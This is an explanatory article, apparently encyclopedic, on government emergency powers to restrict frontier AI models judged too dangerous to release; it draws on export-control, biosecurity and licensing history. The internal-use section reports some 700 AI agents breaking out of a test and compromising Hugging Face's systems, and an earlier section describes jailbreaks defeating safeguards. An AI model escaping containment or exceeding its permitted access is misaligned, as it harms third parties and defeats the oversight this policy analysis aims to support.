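# Emergency rules for access to frontier AI models judged too dangerous to release

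## What can be restricted when a model is judged too dangerous

Emergency rules for access to frontier AI models let a government stop, delay or narrow the use of a model that appears too dangerous for open release. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, and the danger that prompted action in 2026 was skill with software. A model that can find an unknown flaw in a web browser helps an intruder exploit it as much as it helps an engineer repair it. In April the American developer Anthropic kept its model Claude Mythos Preview from the public for that reason, as RTÉ's *Fail Safe* reported, and on 12 June the US government issued an order that took two later Anthropic models offline. No standing procedure governed either decision. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, found that the United States had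 neither a standard process for evaluating such risks nor a graded set of remedies. The gap extends beyond the United States. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found that seven contained a binding requirement to stop anything.

### Weights, classifiers and jailbreaks

Training produces a very large file of numbers, the model's weights. Anyone who holds the weights can run and alter the model without the developer. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the weights of the leading downloadable models at about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or even 100,000 specialised processors, but a cluster of only a few can run the finished model.

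Most people have only hosted access to a model, which means the weights stay on the provider's servers and users send requests to the model through a website, an app or a programming interface (API). If a model is open-weight, anyone may download its weights.

With hosted access, the developer can put other software between the customer and the model. One example is a safeguard classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those it rates as dangerous. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released one model as two products (The Hacker News, 2026). The public got Claude Fable 5, with classifiers that passed requests about hacking, biology or chemistry to a weaker model. A vetted group of defenders got Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model without the cyber safeguards. So a version fit for the public and a version thought too dangerous for it may have the same weights.

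A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to give help that its safeguards should block. It is narrow if it unlocks one behaviour and universal if it unlocks a whole class of them. Developers expect some jailbreaks to succeed, so besides training the model to refuse, they add classifiers and check accounts afterwards for signs of abuse. An update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reported that skilled attackers still got past safeguards about half the time when given ten attempts. Newer models do better. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its model Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of the company's own cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for its predecessor. However, an attacker who fails can usually try again.

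### Where someone can intervene, and what can be undone

Training is the earliest point at which a model can be restricted, and the only one at which the dangerous model does not yet exist. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model improves by trial and reward, for two weeks on its newest models. It held back its largest planned run for longer, restarting it on 28 August. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company wanted to secure its research systems first. A pause like this delays work and costs money but is otherwise fully reversible. A finished model may be harder to undo, because Barnett argues that once other states know it exists, its owner may have no way to prove that every copy is gone. Ordinary training already spreads copies over many chips and saves versions along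 the way. American regulators have faced this problem on a smaller scale. Perez recounts how the Federal Trade Commission ordered the photo company Everalbum in 2021 to delete face-recognition models it had built without proper consent, and relied on the company's sworn statement as proof. Acting as early as training is difficult because, as Barnett concedes, nobody knows what a system will be able to do before someone has trained it.

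Even when no customer may use a finished model, the company still uses it internally to write code and run experiments, and still tests it. This internal use can itself cause harm. In July 2026, according to Perez, some 700 OpenAI agents (models acting through software tools with little supervision) broke out of a test and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Because the developer owns the machines, it can cut off its own staff and agents within minutes. On 7 August OpenAI partly restricted internal use of Astra, pausing work that did not yet meet stricter security controls. Cutting off internal access cannot undo what an agent has already done in someone else's network, or stop a thief who has already copied the weights from using them.

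The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats the release of a model's weights as irreversible, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that the risks cross borders and that users can remove the safeguards relatively easily. If the developer had shared the weights with only a few partners, Barnett thinks authorities might stop them spreading further but could hardly verify that nobody had made another copy. There is still a serious case for openness. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) calls open-weight models a powerful driver of innovation and proposes release in tiers, with each decision tied to testable safety criteria. Any such rule has to apply before release, because an emergency order issued afterward cannot recall the weights.

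A provider can shut off a hosted model after release. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) points out that customers can therefore lose access at any time and without notice through an administrative order. The provider can also restore access, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 after 18 days, but customers can't recover the lost time. In *Deployment corrections*, an early study of how developers might respond to incidents, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) warned that a full shutdown could break the products customers had built on a model and, in some industries, cause deaths. Shutting off the model also doesn't always stop an agent from acting. An agent consists of a model and a separate program that carries out its instructions, often on another firm's servers, and Perez notes that the program may go on executing instructions it has already received. A shutdown also doesn't undo messages already sent,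 payments made or records changed.

A provider can instead restrict particular users, by blocking some or by admitting only those on an approved list. This spares everyone else, provided the company knows who its users are. It can identify paying customers fairly easily, but not people who reach the model through another company's product. In June, an order about foreigners also shut out Americans because Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality. A provider can close or reopen an account in moments, but the user keeps any code the model has written and still knows about any flaws it has found. Approved accounts also become worth stealing, a risk that O'Brien and colleagues include in one of their scenarios.

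The narrowest restrictions apply to particular outputs. Besides filtering answers, a provider can cap the number of requests per hour or deny the model certain tools, such as a web browser. It can loosen all of these limits the next day. Errors in the safeguards can disrupt legitimate work. Anthropic said that Fable 5's safeguards sometimes caught harmless requests, though they triggered in under 5% of sessions on average, and OpenAI warned that Astra's checks would at times interrupt defensive security work. Filters can also let harmful answers through, and a provider cannot recall an answer once it has reached an attacker.

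### Five legal tools

Developers hold nearly all these controls. Whether the law or the technology for stopping a system is more often missing depends on the kind of system. Perez had two language models code 1,213 reported incidents of AI harm and found that nobody stopped the system in about 80% of them. In 632 cases a stop was possible but absent, and in 506 of those legal authority was missing. This result depends on counting deepfakes as a legal gap. For agents, the technical capacity was usually missing instead, so a new legal power may not be enough for a model that can break into computers unaided.

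Licensing forbids an activity until an authority permits it. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) judged that a full American licensing regime would almost certainly need new legislation, though older statutes might supply parts of the regime. A government can also get much of the effect of licensing without calling it that. The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the Trump administration, argues that the White House already runs the equivalent of a licensing regime, since it decides what standards models must meet, who gets them early and when the public may have them.

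Trusted access gives stronger or less restricted capabilities only to users who have passed a check of their identity and purpose. When OpenAI announced in September that it would soon release Astra, Fortune (2026) reported that only a handful of partners would get Astra's most advanced cyber capabilities.

Disclosure rules require a developer to reveal risks, tests or incidents but let the company decide whether to release the model. California's law on frontier models is an example. The law firm CMS noted in *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models* that the law does not prohibit releasing a model with catastrophic risks, and that the maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

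Export controls require a licence before certain goods, software or technology reach foreign countries or foreign persons. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs them for dual-use items, which have both civilian and military or harmful uses. BIS can impose a licence requirement on a single company by sending it an "is-informed" letter, which takes effect immediately and needs no public rulemaking.

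An emergency order suspends or restricts a model for a limited time because of an imminent danger. Under a similar power in South Korea, the head of any central government agency may require developers, providers or users to activate an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life or body. Perez doubts that this would work in a real emergency, because the power is spread across the whole government and no dedicated institution supports it. Vietnam's AI law lets the authorities require a suspension or recall after a serious incident. No American AI law grants a comparable power.

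### Four tests of an emergency rule

A standing rule applies to a whole class of models before anything has gone wrong, while an emergency rule applies to one or a few models because of something that has just come to light. The two differ in what evidence triggers them, how quickly they become binding, how long they last, and how they are reviewed. A standing rule can take months to write and then last indefinitely, because affected companies can argue about it in advance. Companies don't get that chance with an emergency rule, so it has to be short-lived and reviewed later to compensate.

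Such powers have existed in other industries for decades. The table compares two of these powers, both described by Perez, with the order Rasser proposes for AI models.

| Power | Trigger | Speed | Duration | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX, 2019 | Second crash, cause not yet known | Immediate, within days of the crash | No end date; over in November 2020, with required repairs | Courts, afterwards |
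| Emergency order under the US Clean Air Act | Danger for which a lawsuit is not practicable | Immediate, on the regulator's own order | Up to 60 days | Courts, afterwards |
| Rasser's proposed order | Credible, acute threat from a model | 72-hour review, then a temporary order | Lapses without a validated written finding within 30 days | Courts, with the burden of proof on the government |

The aircraft order ended on proof of repair, while the pollution order ends on a set date. An order that requires proof can last longer than is justified if the authority is slow or unwilling to accept the evidence. An order with a set end date may expire while the danger remains, a risk Rasser accepts deliberately to force the government to validate its case. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* similarly says that when the time for a pre-release review runs out, the model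 should be released unless officials name a legal power to withhold it and state their reasons.

Rasser argues that reviewers could evaluate a frontier model in 72 hours, even though developers test their own for months, because they would only have to check one specific claim against results they already held from routine testing. The emergency power therefore depends on a standing power to test models. A fast response could also stop short of a total shutdown. Under Rasser's proposal, a narrow jailbreak would call for a repair and closer monitoring, while a moderate boost to misuse would call for narrower access and better logging. Only an acute threat to national security would trigger the emergency order.

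The trigger is the least settled of the four. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, complained in July that the industry had no clear public standard for what makes a model dangerous. The government's voluntary preview of new models had a threshold, but RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* notes that it was classified. Secrecy may keep attackers from learning what officials fear most, but it also keeps developers from knowing in advance whether they are about to cross the threshold.

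### Who makes the judgement

According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, the leading laboratories increasingly understand what their models can do weeks or months before the institutions that must defend against misuse. In one such case, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its model Astra had reached "Critical", the level at which a model can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. About three weeks later, it concluded that Astra had reached that level and that the safeguards were good enough for release. Both conclusions may well be right, but OpenAI was judging its own product against a threshold it had written itself, while seeking customers for cyber defence. Even a scrupulous developer cannot foresee everything, because users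 keep finding new ways to extend a model after release.

Outside evaluators have less at stake commercially than a developer and can test its claims. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the claims about Mythos Preview and confirmed that the model could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks. Such evaluators can establish what a model did under test, but they know less about how customers use it and depend on the developer for access.

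A government agency can provide information that neither of them has, such as intelligence about who is trying to misuse a model, and it can compare models from rival companies. The American candidate is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models. By July 2026, according to Rasser's figures, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations and had agreements with five developers. It had about 30 staff and had received about $30 million since 2024. The commerce secretary, whose department issued the June order, could remove its leadership at will.

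Courts are slow and know only what the parties tell them. In some fields, American law still requires the government to go to court before it acts. A workplace inspector who finds an imminent danger, for example, cannot close the plant, and the Secretary of Labor has to ask a district court for an order. More often, judges review an agency's action afterwards, when they can examine whether it had the power to act and reasons for doing so. Perez gives the example of the six-month ban on deepwater drilling that followed the Deepwater Horizon blowout in 2010. A district court blocked the ban, faulting the government for assuming that every rig was as dangerous as the one that had failed. The government withdrew the ban and issued another to the same effect. An appeals court held that this was not contempt, because the injunction covered only the first ban.

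## How dual-use technology was controlled before frontier AI

In June 2026 the Commerce Department had no statute about AI models to rely on. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) concluded that the department's order to Anthropic most likely rested on export-control law, although the government had not published the order's text. Diplomats and officials built that law for lasers, radar and machine tools. They had twice extended it to software, first to encryption and later to hacking tools, and had to retreat both times.

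### From a list in Vienna to a licence

Most dual-use controls start as entries on a list that several governments have agreed on. The broadest list comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that meets in Vienna and includes the United States, Russia, India and most of Europe, but not China. It replaced COCOM, a Cold War regime aimed at the Eastern bloc. COCOM's 17 members dissolved it in March 1994. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *About Us* page, the group keeps a munitions list and a dual-use list with nine categories, from special materials to aerospace. The group cannot stop a shipment. Members tell each other about certain sales and refusals every six months, and each decides alone whether to allow a transfer.

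Every change to the lists needs the consent of all members at a meeting usually held once a year, so each member has a veto. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) records that in December 2025 members revised entries on lasers, parachutes and ceramic composites, and dropped some temperature sensors that no longer had military significance. SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms and conflict, reports that Russia has used its veto to block several additions, and that a growing number of states have responded by adopting controls outside the group.

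An agreed entry does not bind companies until a government writes it into national law. In September 2026, about nine months after the Vienna meeting, the European Commission updated the EU's list to match the 2025 decisions, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026). In the United States, BIS maintains the Commerce Control List, on which every entry has a classification number. One example is 4D004, which BIS added in the Federal Register rule *Information Security Controls* (2021). The 4 stands for computers, the D for software, and the remaining digits identify the entry. It covers software specially designed or modified to generate, direct or deliver "intrusion software", a term explained below.

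An exporter first works out which number, if any, fits the product. The entry then gives the reasons for control, in this case national security and anti-terrorism, and the exporter checks those reasons against the destination on a country chart. For 4D004, the national-security column requires a licence for every country except Canada. But the destination is only part of the test, because what the buyer will do with the item matters too. BIS's latest chip rule, Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), shows both kinds of requirement. Since 19 November an exporter has needed a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, with an exclusion for American-owned buyers. An exporter also needs one, wherever the data centre stands, if it knows that the centre will supply large amounts of computing power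 to companies headquartered in China. (The same rule formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era licensing scheme that nobody had enforced.)

If a licence is required, the exporter checks whether an exception allows the shipment without an application, under certain conditions. If not, it applies for a licence and officials review the case. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, a wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. Civil penalties can reach twice the value of the transaction and can be imposed without proof of intent. BIS can also take away a company's right to export. A company unsure of its product's classification therefore has good reason to assume the strictest one that might apply.

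### Exports that never leave the country, and rules for one company

If an engineer in Ohio shows controlled designs to a colleague who is an Iranian citizen, American law treats this as an export to Iran, even if the designs never leave the country. This "deemed export" rule applies to technology and source code released to a foreign person inside the United States, and a conversation or a look at a screen can count as a release. Permanent residents and refugees do not count as foreign persons. The rule also does not cover object code, the compiled form of a program that a computer runs directly, because lawmakers were more worried about foreigners learning how a thing works than about their using it.

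The is-informed letter addresses another weakness of control lists, which is that they are slow to change. Just Security describes it as a private notice that a company needs a licence for activity that Commerce finds may involve weapons of mass destruction. Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, often as a first step towards a public rule. In August 2022 Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, told investors it had received a letter requiring a licence, with immediate effect, to sell its A100 and H100 chips to China or Russia. The requirement also covered any future Nvidia chip that matched the A100 on two measures of performance, so the company could not avoid it by renaming the product. In October BIS published general rules on advanced chips. Another letter, in April 2025, covered the H20, which Nvidia had designed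 to stay within those rules, and the company warned of a charge of up to $5.5 billion.

A letter can therefore impose in a day a control that would take years to impose through a list. But other companies get no notice, outsiders have no chance to point out errors, and the recipient has little hope of a hearing. Congress exempted export rules from the ordinary requirements of notice and public comment. FindLaw's *Controls on Export of Encryption Source Code in Jeopardy* (1999) noted that judges almost never reviewed such decisions, and that almost the only way to get a review was to claim a violation of a constitutional right, as one graduate student had done.

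### Encryption as a munition

Until late 1996, the State Department licensed encryption software under the same regulations as weapons. It worried that good encryption would stop American intelligence agencies from reading foreign communications. By then, however, banks, shops and ordinary people also needed encryption.

Daniel Bernstein, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, noticed that US export rules covered encryption but not hash functions, which turn any input into a fixed-size output that is hard to reverse. He wrote a program called Snuffle, less than four printed pages long, to show that anyone could build encryption from a hash function. The code left out the hash function, so it could not encrypt anything by itself. Bernstein asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish it. The department replied that Snuffle was a munition and that he needed a licence for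 the code, a set of instructions in English and his academic paper. It dropped the requirement for the paper in June 1995, after he had sued.

President Clinton moved control of civilian encryption exports to the Commerce Department in December 1996, but exporters still needed a licence. An author could print source code in a book without permission, yet needed a licence to distribute the same code on a floppy disk. Posting it online counted as an export unless the author took steps to keep foreigners from downloading it. Officials had no standard for judging applications more specific than whether the export was consistent with national security and foreign policy. They had 90 days to decide, but the time limit stopped running if they referred a case to the President. No court could review the final decision.

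In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), a Ninth Circuit panel ruled two to one for Bernstein. Judge Betty Fletcher reasoned that programmers write source code for other people to read as well as for machines, and that cryptographers use it much as mathematicians use equations. She concluded that requiring a licence before publication was therefore a prior restraint on speech, which American courts accept only with strict safeguards, including a short, fixed time limit and prompt review by a judge. The encryption rules had neither. Judge Thomas Nelson, dissenting, accepted that academics sometimes use code to express ideas, but thought that nearly everyone else wants it for what it does, so exporting it is more like shipping a device than publishing an article.

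The majority kept its holding narrow. It left open whether object code deserves the same protection, and said that much software is not expressive. It also noted that the government had not claimed that publishing Snuffle would directly and immediately endanger national security, a danger that the Supreme Court has suggested could also justify such a restraint. An official defending an emergency order over an AI model would presumably make that claim.

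*Bernstein* never became settled law, because the full court agreed later in 1999 to rehear the case and the panel's opinion lost its force. In January 2000 the Commerce Department let people post public source code after notifying officials, and let companies sell mass-market encryption abroad after a technical review. A few months later another appeals court, in *Junger v. Daley*, also held that the Constitution protects source code as speech. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015) notes that most encryption items qualified for a licence exception. The litigation surely added to the pressure, but no final judgment forced the government to relax the controls. The controls had also been failing to stop encryption from spreading abroad. By the time Phil Zimmermann faced a criminal investigation over the release of his encryption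 program PGP on the internet, people were using copies of it all over the world.

### Intrusion software, 2013 to 2022

The second case, export controls on intrusion software, began with a cause that most security researchers would have supported. Activists had found that European companies were selling surveillance systems to governments that tortured dissidents, including Libya's. Lawfare's *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* recounts that the British and French governments responded by negotiating two additions to the Wassenaar dual-use list in 2013. The addition on intrusion software caused the trouble. Covington's *Wassenaar cyber-surveillance controls and US exceptionalism* (2018) gives the agreed definition, which in plain terms covers software that is designed or modified to evade monitoring tools or defeat a device's protections, and that either takes or alters data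 or makes a program run instructions from outside.

The negotiators listed the equipment and software used to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and the technology needed to develop intrusion software, but not intrusion software itself. They wanted the controls to cover companies selling surveillance platforms without requiring a licence every time one analyst sends another a virus sample.

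BIS proposed an American version in May 2015. It would have required a licence for every destination except Canada, with almost no other exceptions. Officials would have looked favourably on applications to supply the governments of Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. By default, they would have refused applications for products that contained or supported zero-day exploits, which attack flaws unknown to the software's maker. BIS acknowledged that the entry covered penetration-testing products, which companies use to find weak points in their own networks by breaking into them. It asked for comments and received almost 300.

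Martin and Willis (2015) objected on Google's behalf that the company might need thousands of licences, perhaps tens of thousands, because its engineers in different countries discussed flaws by email, in bug-tracking systems and face to face. BIS had said that information about a vulnerability would not be controlled, but Google thought some of it would be. Google also argued that nobody should need a licence to report a bug to the people who can fix it.

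The most searching criticism came from Bratus (2015), a security researcher at Dartmouth College. BIS had tried to reassure researchers that they could still exchange samples of malicious code. Bratus replied that they also need to explain to one another why an attack works and how to find others like it, and that an explanation good enough to protect against a whole class of attacks is also good enough to create such attacks. He listed defensive tools that seemed to fit the definition, including programs that recover files from ransomware and the sealed environments in which antivirus companies run captured malware. Many of his graduate students were foreign, so under the deemed-export rule a meeting in his laboratory could require a licence.

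Bratus also found a flaw in the exemption for published material. Much security research begins under a confidentiality agreement, because a manufacturer will not otherwise let outsiders examine its product. Because this work is unpublished, the controls would have covered it. A researcher who published an attack could therefore have been in a safer legal position than one who discussed it privately with the manufacturer.

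Part of the problem was the way the US had drafted its proposal. EFF (2015), a digital-rights group, pointed out that Britain had put the same entry into law without affecting vulnerability reporting. The agreed text was also partly at fault, and Google argued that only the Wassenaar members could fix that. The US government came to agree, shelved its proposal, and went back to the other members in 2016 and 2017. A participant wrote in The Hill that the group mainly wanted to avoid disrupting the defence of the internet. In December 2017 the members narrowed the entry to "command and control" tools, exempted ordinary software updates, and excluded technology exchanged to report a flaw or respond to an attack.

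BIS put the new text into American law in October 2021. It also created a licence exception, Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE), which lets exporters send the listed tools to most of the world without applying for a licence. ACE does not cover a few embargoed countries, government customers in a longer list of countries, or most private customers in places such as China and Russia. Even there, banks, insurers, hospitals and American subsidiaries may receive most of the listed tools. People may also use ACE there to report vulnerabilities to private parties or help them respond to an attack. Nobody may use ACE if they know, or have reason to know, that the buyer will break into a system without its owner's permission.

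Whether ACE achieves much is disputed. DLA Piper's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021) said the exception depended so heavily on the facts of each sale that it would help with only a narrow subset of transactions. BIS, however, estimated that about 1,010 shipments of the newly listed items would qualify for ACE each year and about 50 would need a licence. It put the paperwork cost of the whole rule at $2,520 a year, which looks low because it counts the time spent filling in applications but not the time spent with lawyers deciding whether to file one. Still, the final rule was much milder than the one Google had feared.

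The BIS rule on spyware exports took effect in January 2022, a little over eight years after the original agreement. That was a very long delay for anyone who wanted to keep spyware from a dictator, but it gave researchers time to find errors that negotiators from 41 countries had missed. If BIS had imposed the 2015 version by letter, companies would have had to obey it before anyone could point out the errors.

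### Vetting people and silencing inventors

Export controls regulate transfers, but after someone mailed anthrax to American politicians and journalists in 2001, Congress chose to control possession of dangerous pathogens and toxins. Under the Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act of 2002, the health and agriculture departments list these "select agents", and a laboratory must register before holding one. The FBI checks everyone who will have access and excludes, among others, convicted felons, fugitives and unlawful drug users. Laboratories holding the most dangerous agents, such as anthrax and the Ebola virus, must also keep assessing whether their staff are trustworthy. Inspectors can arrive unannounced. A laboratory needs approval before sending an agent to another laboratory, and must stop work immediately if regulators suspend its registration.

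This system is demanding but still fallible. In 2015 the Defense Department discovered that Dugway Proving Ground, an Army site in Utah, had for years been sending out live anthrax in samples it believed to be dead. The staff had passed vetting meant to keep out terrorists, but that vetting could not show whether their sterilisation method worked. The rules also cover only the organisms themselves and genetic material from which someone could produce a listed virus. Scientists may still publish a pathogen's genome or a method for growing it, for anyone to read.

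The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 controls only knowledge. The US patent office shows sensitive applications to defence agencies. If an agency concludes that disclosure would harm national security, the office withholds the patent and orders the inventor to keep the invention secret, even if the government funded none of the work. An order lasts up to a year, but the government can renew it indefinitely, and several thousand are in force at any time. An inventor who discloses the invention risks two years in prison. Inventors can appeal to the commerce secretary and seek compensation. In 1978 the office issued an order covering a cipher device invented by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, and lifted it within months after the university protested.

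A secrecy order works best when the inventor has told nobody else. It depends on the inventor applying for a patent, and it cannot make a paper secret again once colleagues have read it.

| Regime | What it controls | Whom officials check | Speed | Published information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export lists and licences | Listed items, and others for certain uses | The buyer and the end user | Often years for a new entry, weeks or months for a licence | Generally exempt |
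| Is-informed letter | Whatever the letter describes | Named customers or whole countries | Immediate | Generally exempt |
| Encryption rules, 1996 to 2000 | Encryption products and source code | The foreign recipient | 90 days, or no limit after referral to the President | Exempt in print, controlled online |
| Intrusion-software rule, from 2022 | Tools that generate, direct or deliver intrusion software | Chiefly foreign governments and buyers in higher-risk countries | Eight years from agreement to rule | Exempt |
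| Select-agent rules | Pathogens and toxins | The laboratory and each person with access | Approval before possession; immediate suspension | Uncontrolled |
| Secrecy orders | The contents of a patent application | Nobody; the order binds the inventor | After agencies have read the application | Cannot be recalled |

### Assumptions that a hosted model breaks

These regimes developed around objects. A licensing officer can classify a laser by its power, which is measurable and will be the same next year. Chip performance also comes down to a few numbers, so the letter to Nvidia could cover chips that did not yet exist. Nobody has a comparable number for how dangerous a model is. Its developer can change its behavior overnight by adjusting a classifier, and the same model can help one customer with homework and another with a break-in. Control-list language also fits models poorly. Entry 4D004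 applies to software "specially designed" or modified for work with intrusion software, and a general-purpose model is arguably not specially designed for anything.

The old regimes also depend on knowing who receives the technology. An export licence names the recipient, and the FBI can check laboratory workers one at a time. A hosted model may have millions of users, including some its provider cannot identify. BIS faced a version of this problem in its November 2026 chip rule, since a Chinese company can rent computing power abroad without importing chips. The rule therefore requires chip exporters and data centres to investigate who owns their customers. These checks may well work for companies that rent enough chips to train a model, because there are few of them and their bills are large. They would not work for someone who wants a model to find one flaw in one program, which takes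 very little computing power. BIS also still attached the rule to chips, which are physical goods that someone has to ship.

Controls on goods work because goods are hard to copy. A country that cannot buy a machine tool may need years to build its own. Encryption had already weakened this assumption, and model weights weaken it further, since a thief can copy in hours what took months to train. With hosted access, only the model's answers leave the provider's servers, and the provider can cut off a customer long after the sale, which an exporter of machine tools cannot do. But an answer containing a working attack on a common program is as easy to copy as any other text. Whether hosted access counts as an export is a separate legal question. The assumption fails completely for open-weight models. They probably also benefit from the exemption for published software, so export law is least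 able to control the models that spread most easily.

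## Proposals to license models and control their weights, 2019 to 2025

AI developers faced the problem of irreversible release before regulators did. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, but declined to publish the full version because it feared that people would use the model to generate fake news, impersonate others by email and automate abuse on social media. OpenAI had trained GPT-2 in four sizes, from 124 million to about 1.5 billion parameters (weights), and it released them from smallest to largest in February, May, August and November. According to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), the delay was meant to allow time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt.

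### What OpenAI learned from the delay

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) gave OpenAI's own account of GPT-2's nine-month staged release. The company monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements. People there discussed misusing GPT-2, probably because of the press coverage, but the discussion had declined by mid-May. OpenAI found only a few explicit plans for misuse and no clear evidence that people were sharing malicious code, and the people discussing it seemed to know little about machine learning. OpenAI could not see what states and skilled criminal groups were doing, though it knew that several governments had experimented with the model.

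OpenAI gave outside researchers early access to GPT-2 under a legal agreement or through a secure interface, and their results were less reassuring. In a Cornell study, readers found hand-picked fake news stories from the two largest versions about as credible as real *New York Times* articles. A team at the Middlebury Institute trained GPT-2 further on extremist writing, and it produced text consistent with the ideology. OpenAI's best detector recognised the full model's text with about 95% accuracy, which would still mean a large number of mistakes on a site with millions of posts.

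This evidence doesn't settle whether the original fear was excessive, because OpenAI monitored only attackers who talked in public. Students in Munich and at Brown University replicated GPT-2 before OpenAI released the full version, and the Brown group published a similar model, partly to prove that it could. The replications show that OpenAI could not have held the model back for long. Solaiman and colleagues conceded that secrecy would no longer work once OpenAI had described the model and released its smaller versions.

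Staged release had two other weaknesses. OpenAI chose its own testers, who might have worried about losing access if they reported something unflattering. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* proposed that a neutral board choose the testers. A developer could also lose control of the timetable. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, planning to release the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

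### Structured access

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) argued that the debate about GPT-2 and similar models had treated a model only as information to be published or withheld, although a model is also a tool that people can use without owning a copy. It gave the example of DialoGPT, a chatbot from Microsoft researchers who worried about its offensive replies and so published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. The model was unusable without that code, but anyone who found a substitute online could use it for any purpose, so no partial publication could have limited people to harmless uses.

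Under structured access, the developer keeps the model and offers a controlled way of using it. Shevlane divided the controls into two kinds. Use controls determine who may use the model and for what, through the model's design or procedures such as vetting customers. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from retraining the model to remove those limits or building a copy without them. Both kinds are easier to enforce when the developer hosts the model, because users have no copy to alter and the developer can withdraw a capability that turns out to be unsafe. OpenAI had already offered GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, this way since 2020, partly for commercial reasons.

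One worry is that hosting gives a few companies too much power. Shevlane replied that the company hosting a model doesn't have to decide who gets access, since developers could pass such decisions to other bodies and governments could regulate them. Hosting also makes regulation easier because one identifiable company can turn the model off, which is why the US order of June 2026 took effect worldwide.

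### The licensing proposal of 2023

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) suggested that a developer should need a government licence to deploy a frontier model widely, and perhaps another to develop one. The 24 researchers who wrote it included some from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They were concerned that dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, that safeguards on a released model can fail, and that models spread quickly through publication, imitation or theft. They suggested licensing because fines come only after the harm.

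The licence would cover general-purpose models that could pose severe risks to public safety. As a first approximation, regulators could look for models trained with a very large amount of computation. The paper mentions 10^26 operations, perhaps more than anyone had used by then, but describes its definition as not yet precise enough for a law.

To get a deployment licence, a developer would have to show that it met safety standards. It would test the model for dangerous capabilities during and after training, and check how reliably the model did what its users and developer intended. Outside experts would repeat these tests and checks, with enough access and time to do them properly, and publish their findings or send them to a regulator. The findings would determine how the developer could release the model.

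| Finding | Example in the paper | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| No severe risk | A chatbot that answers schoolchildren's biology questions | No extra restrictions |
| No severe risk found, but real uncertainty | An assistant that reads and summarises science as well as a person | Limits on sharing weights; close monitoring, for perhaps 12 months |
| Severe risks, but some safe uses | An assistant that helps design vaccines and could also predict pathogens that evade them | Identity checks on users, banned uses, limits on further training |
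| Severe risks that safeguards cannot reliably contain | An assistant that could design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture | No release; protection against theft; possible deletion |

A development licence would apply before a model's release, because thieves can already steal the model by then and companies already use it internally. It might require strong security and a risk assessment before each new training run. Anderljung and colleagues compared it to the special certificates for experimental aircraft and to the American rules on dangerous pathogens.

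The regulator could revoke a licence, as banking supervisors can. Developers would repeat a lighter version of the risk assessment about every three months. They would also keep the legal and technical ability to withdraw a model at short notice, for example by not publishing its weights until doing so seemed safe. The paper also advised against using such models where a sudden withdrawal would be dangerous. It did not say which agency should hold these powers.

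In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed a one-page framework for an AI law, with licensing as its first item. According to the text published by Blumenthal's office, companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition, would have to register with an independent oversight body. A licence would depend on risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and reporting of harmful incidents. The body could audit applicants, and its staff would face strict conflict-of-interest rules. The framework gave the body no express power to recall a model and set no deadline for deciding on applications.

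The senators' licence would have applied much more widely than the one Anderljung and colleagues proposed. GPT-4 was already on sale, and they thought licensing existing systems could impose burdens out of proportion to the risks. They wanted licences only for the most dangerous activities, and only if other methods looked inadequate.

### Objections to licensing

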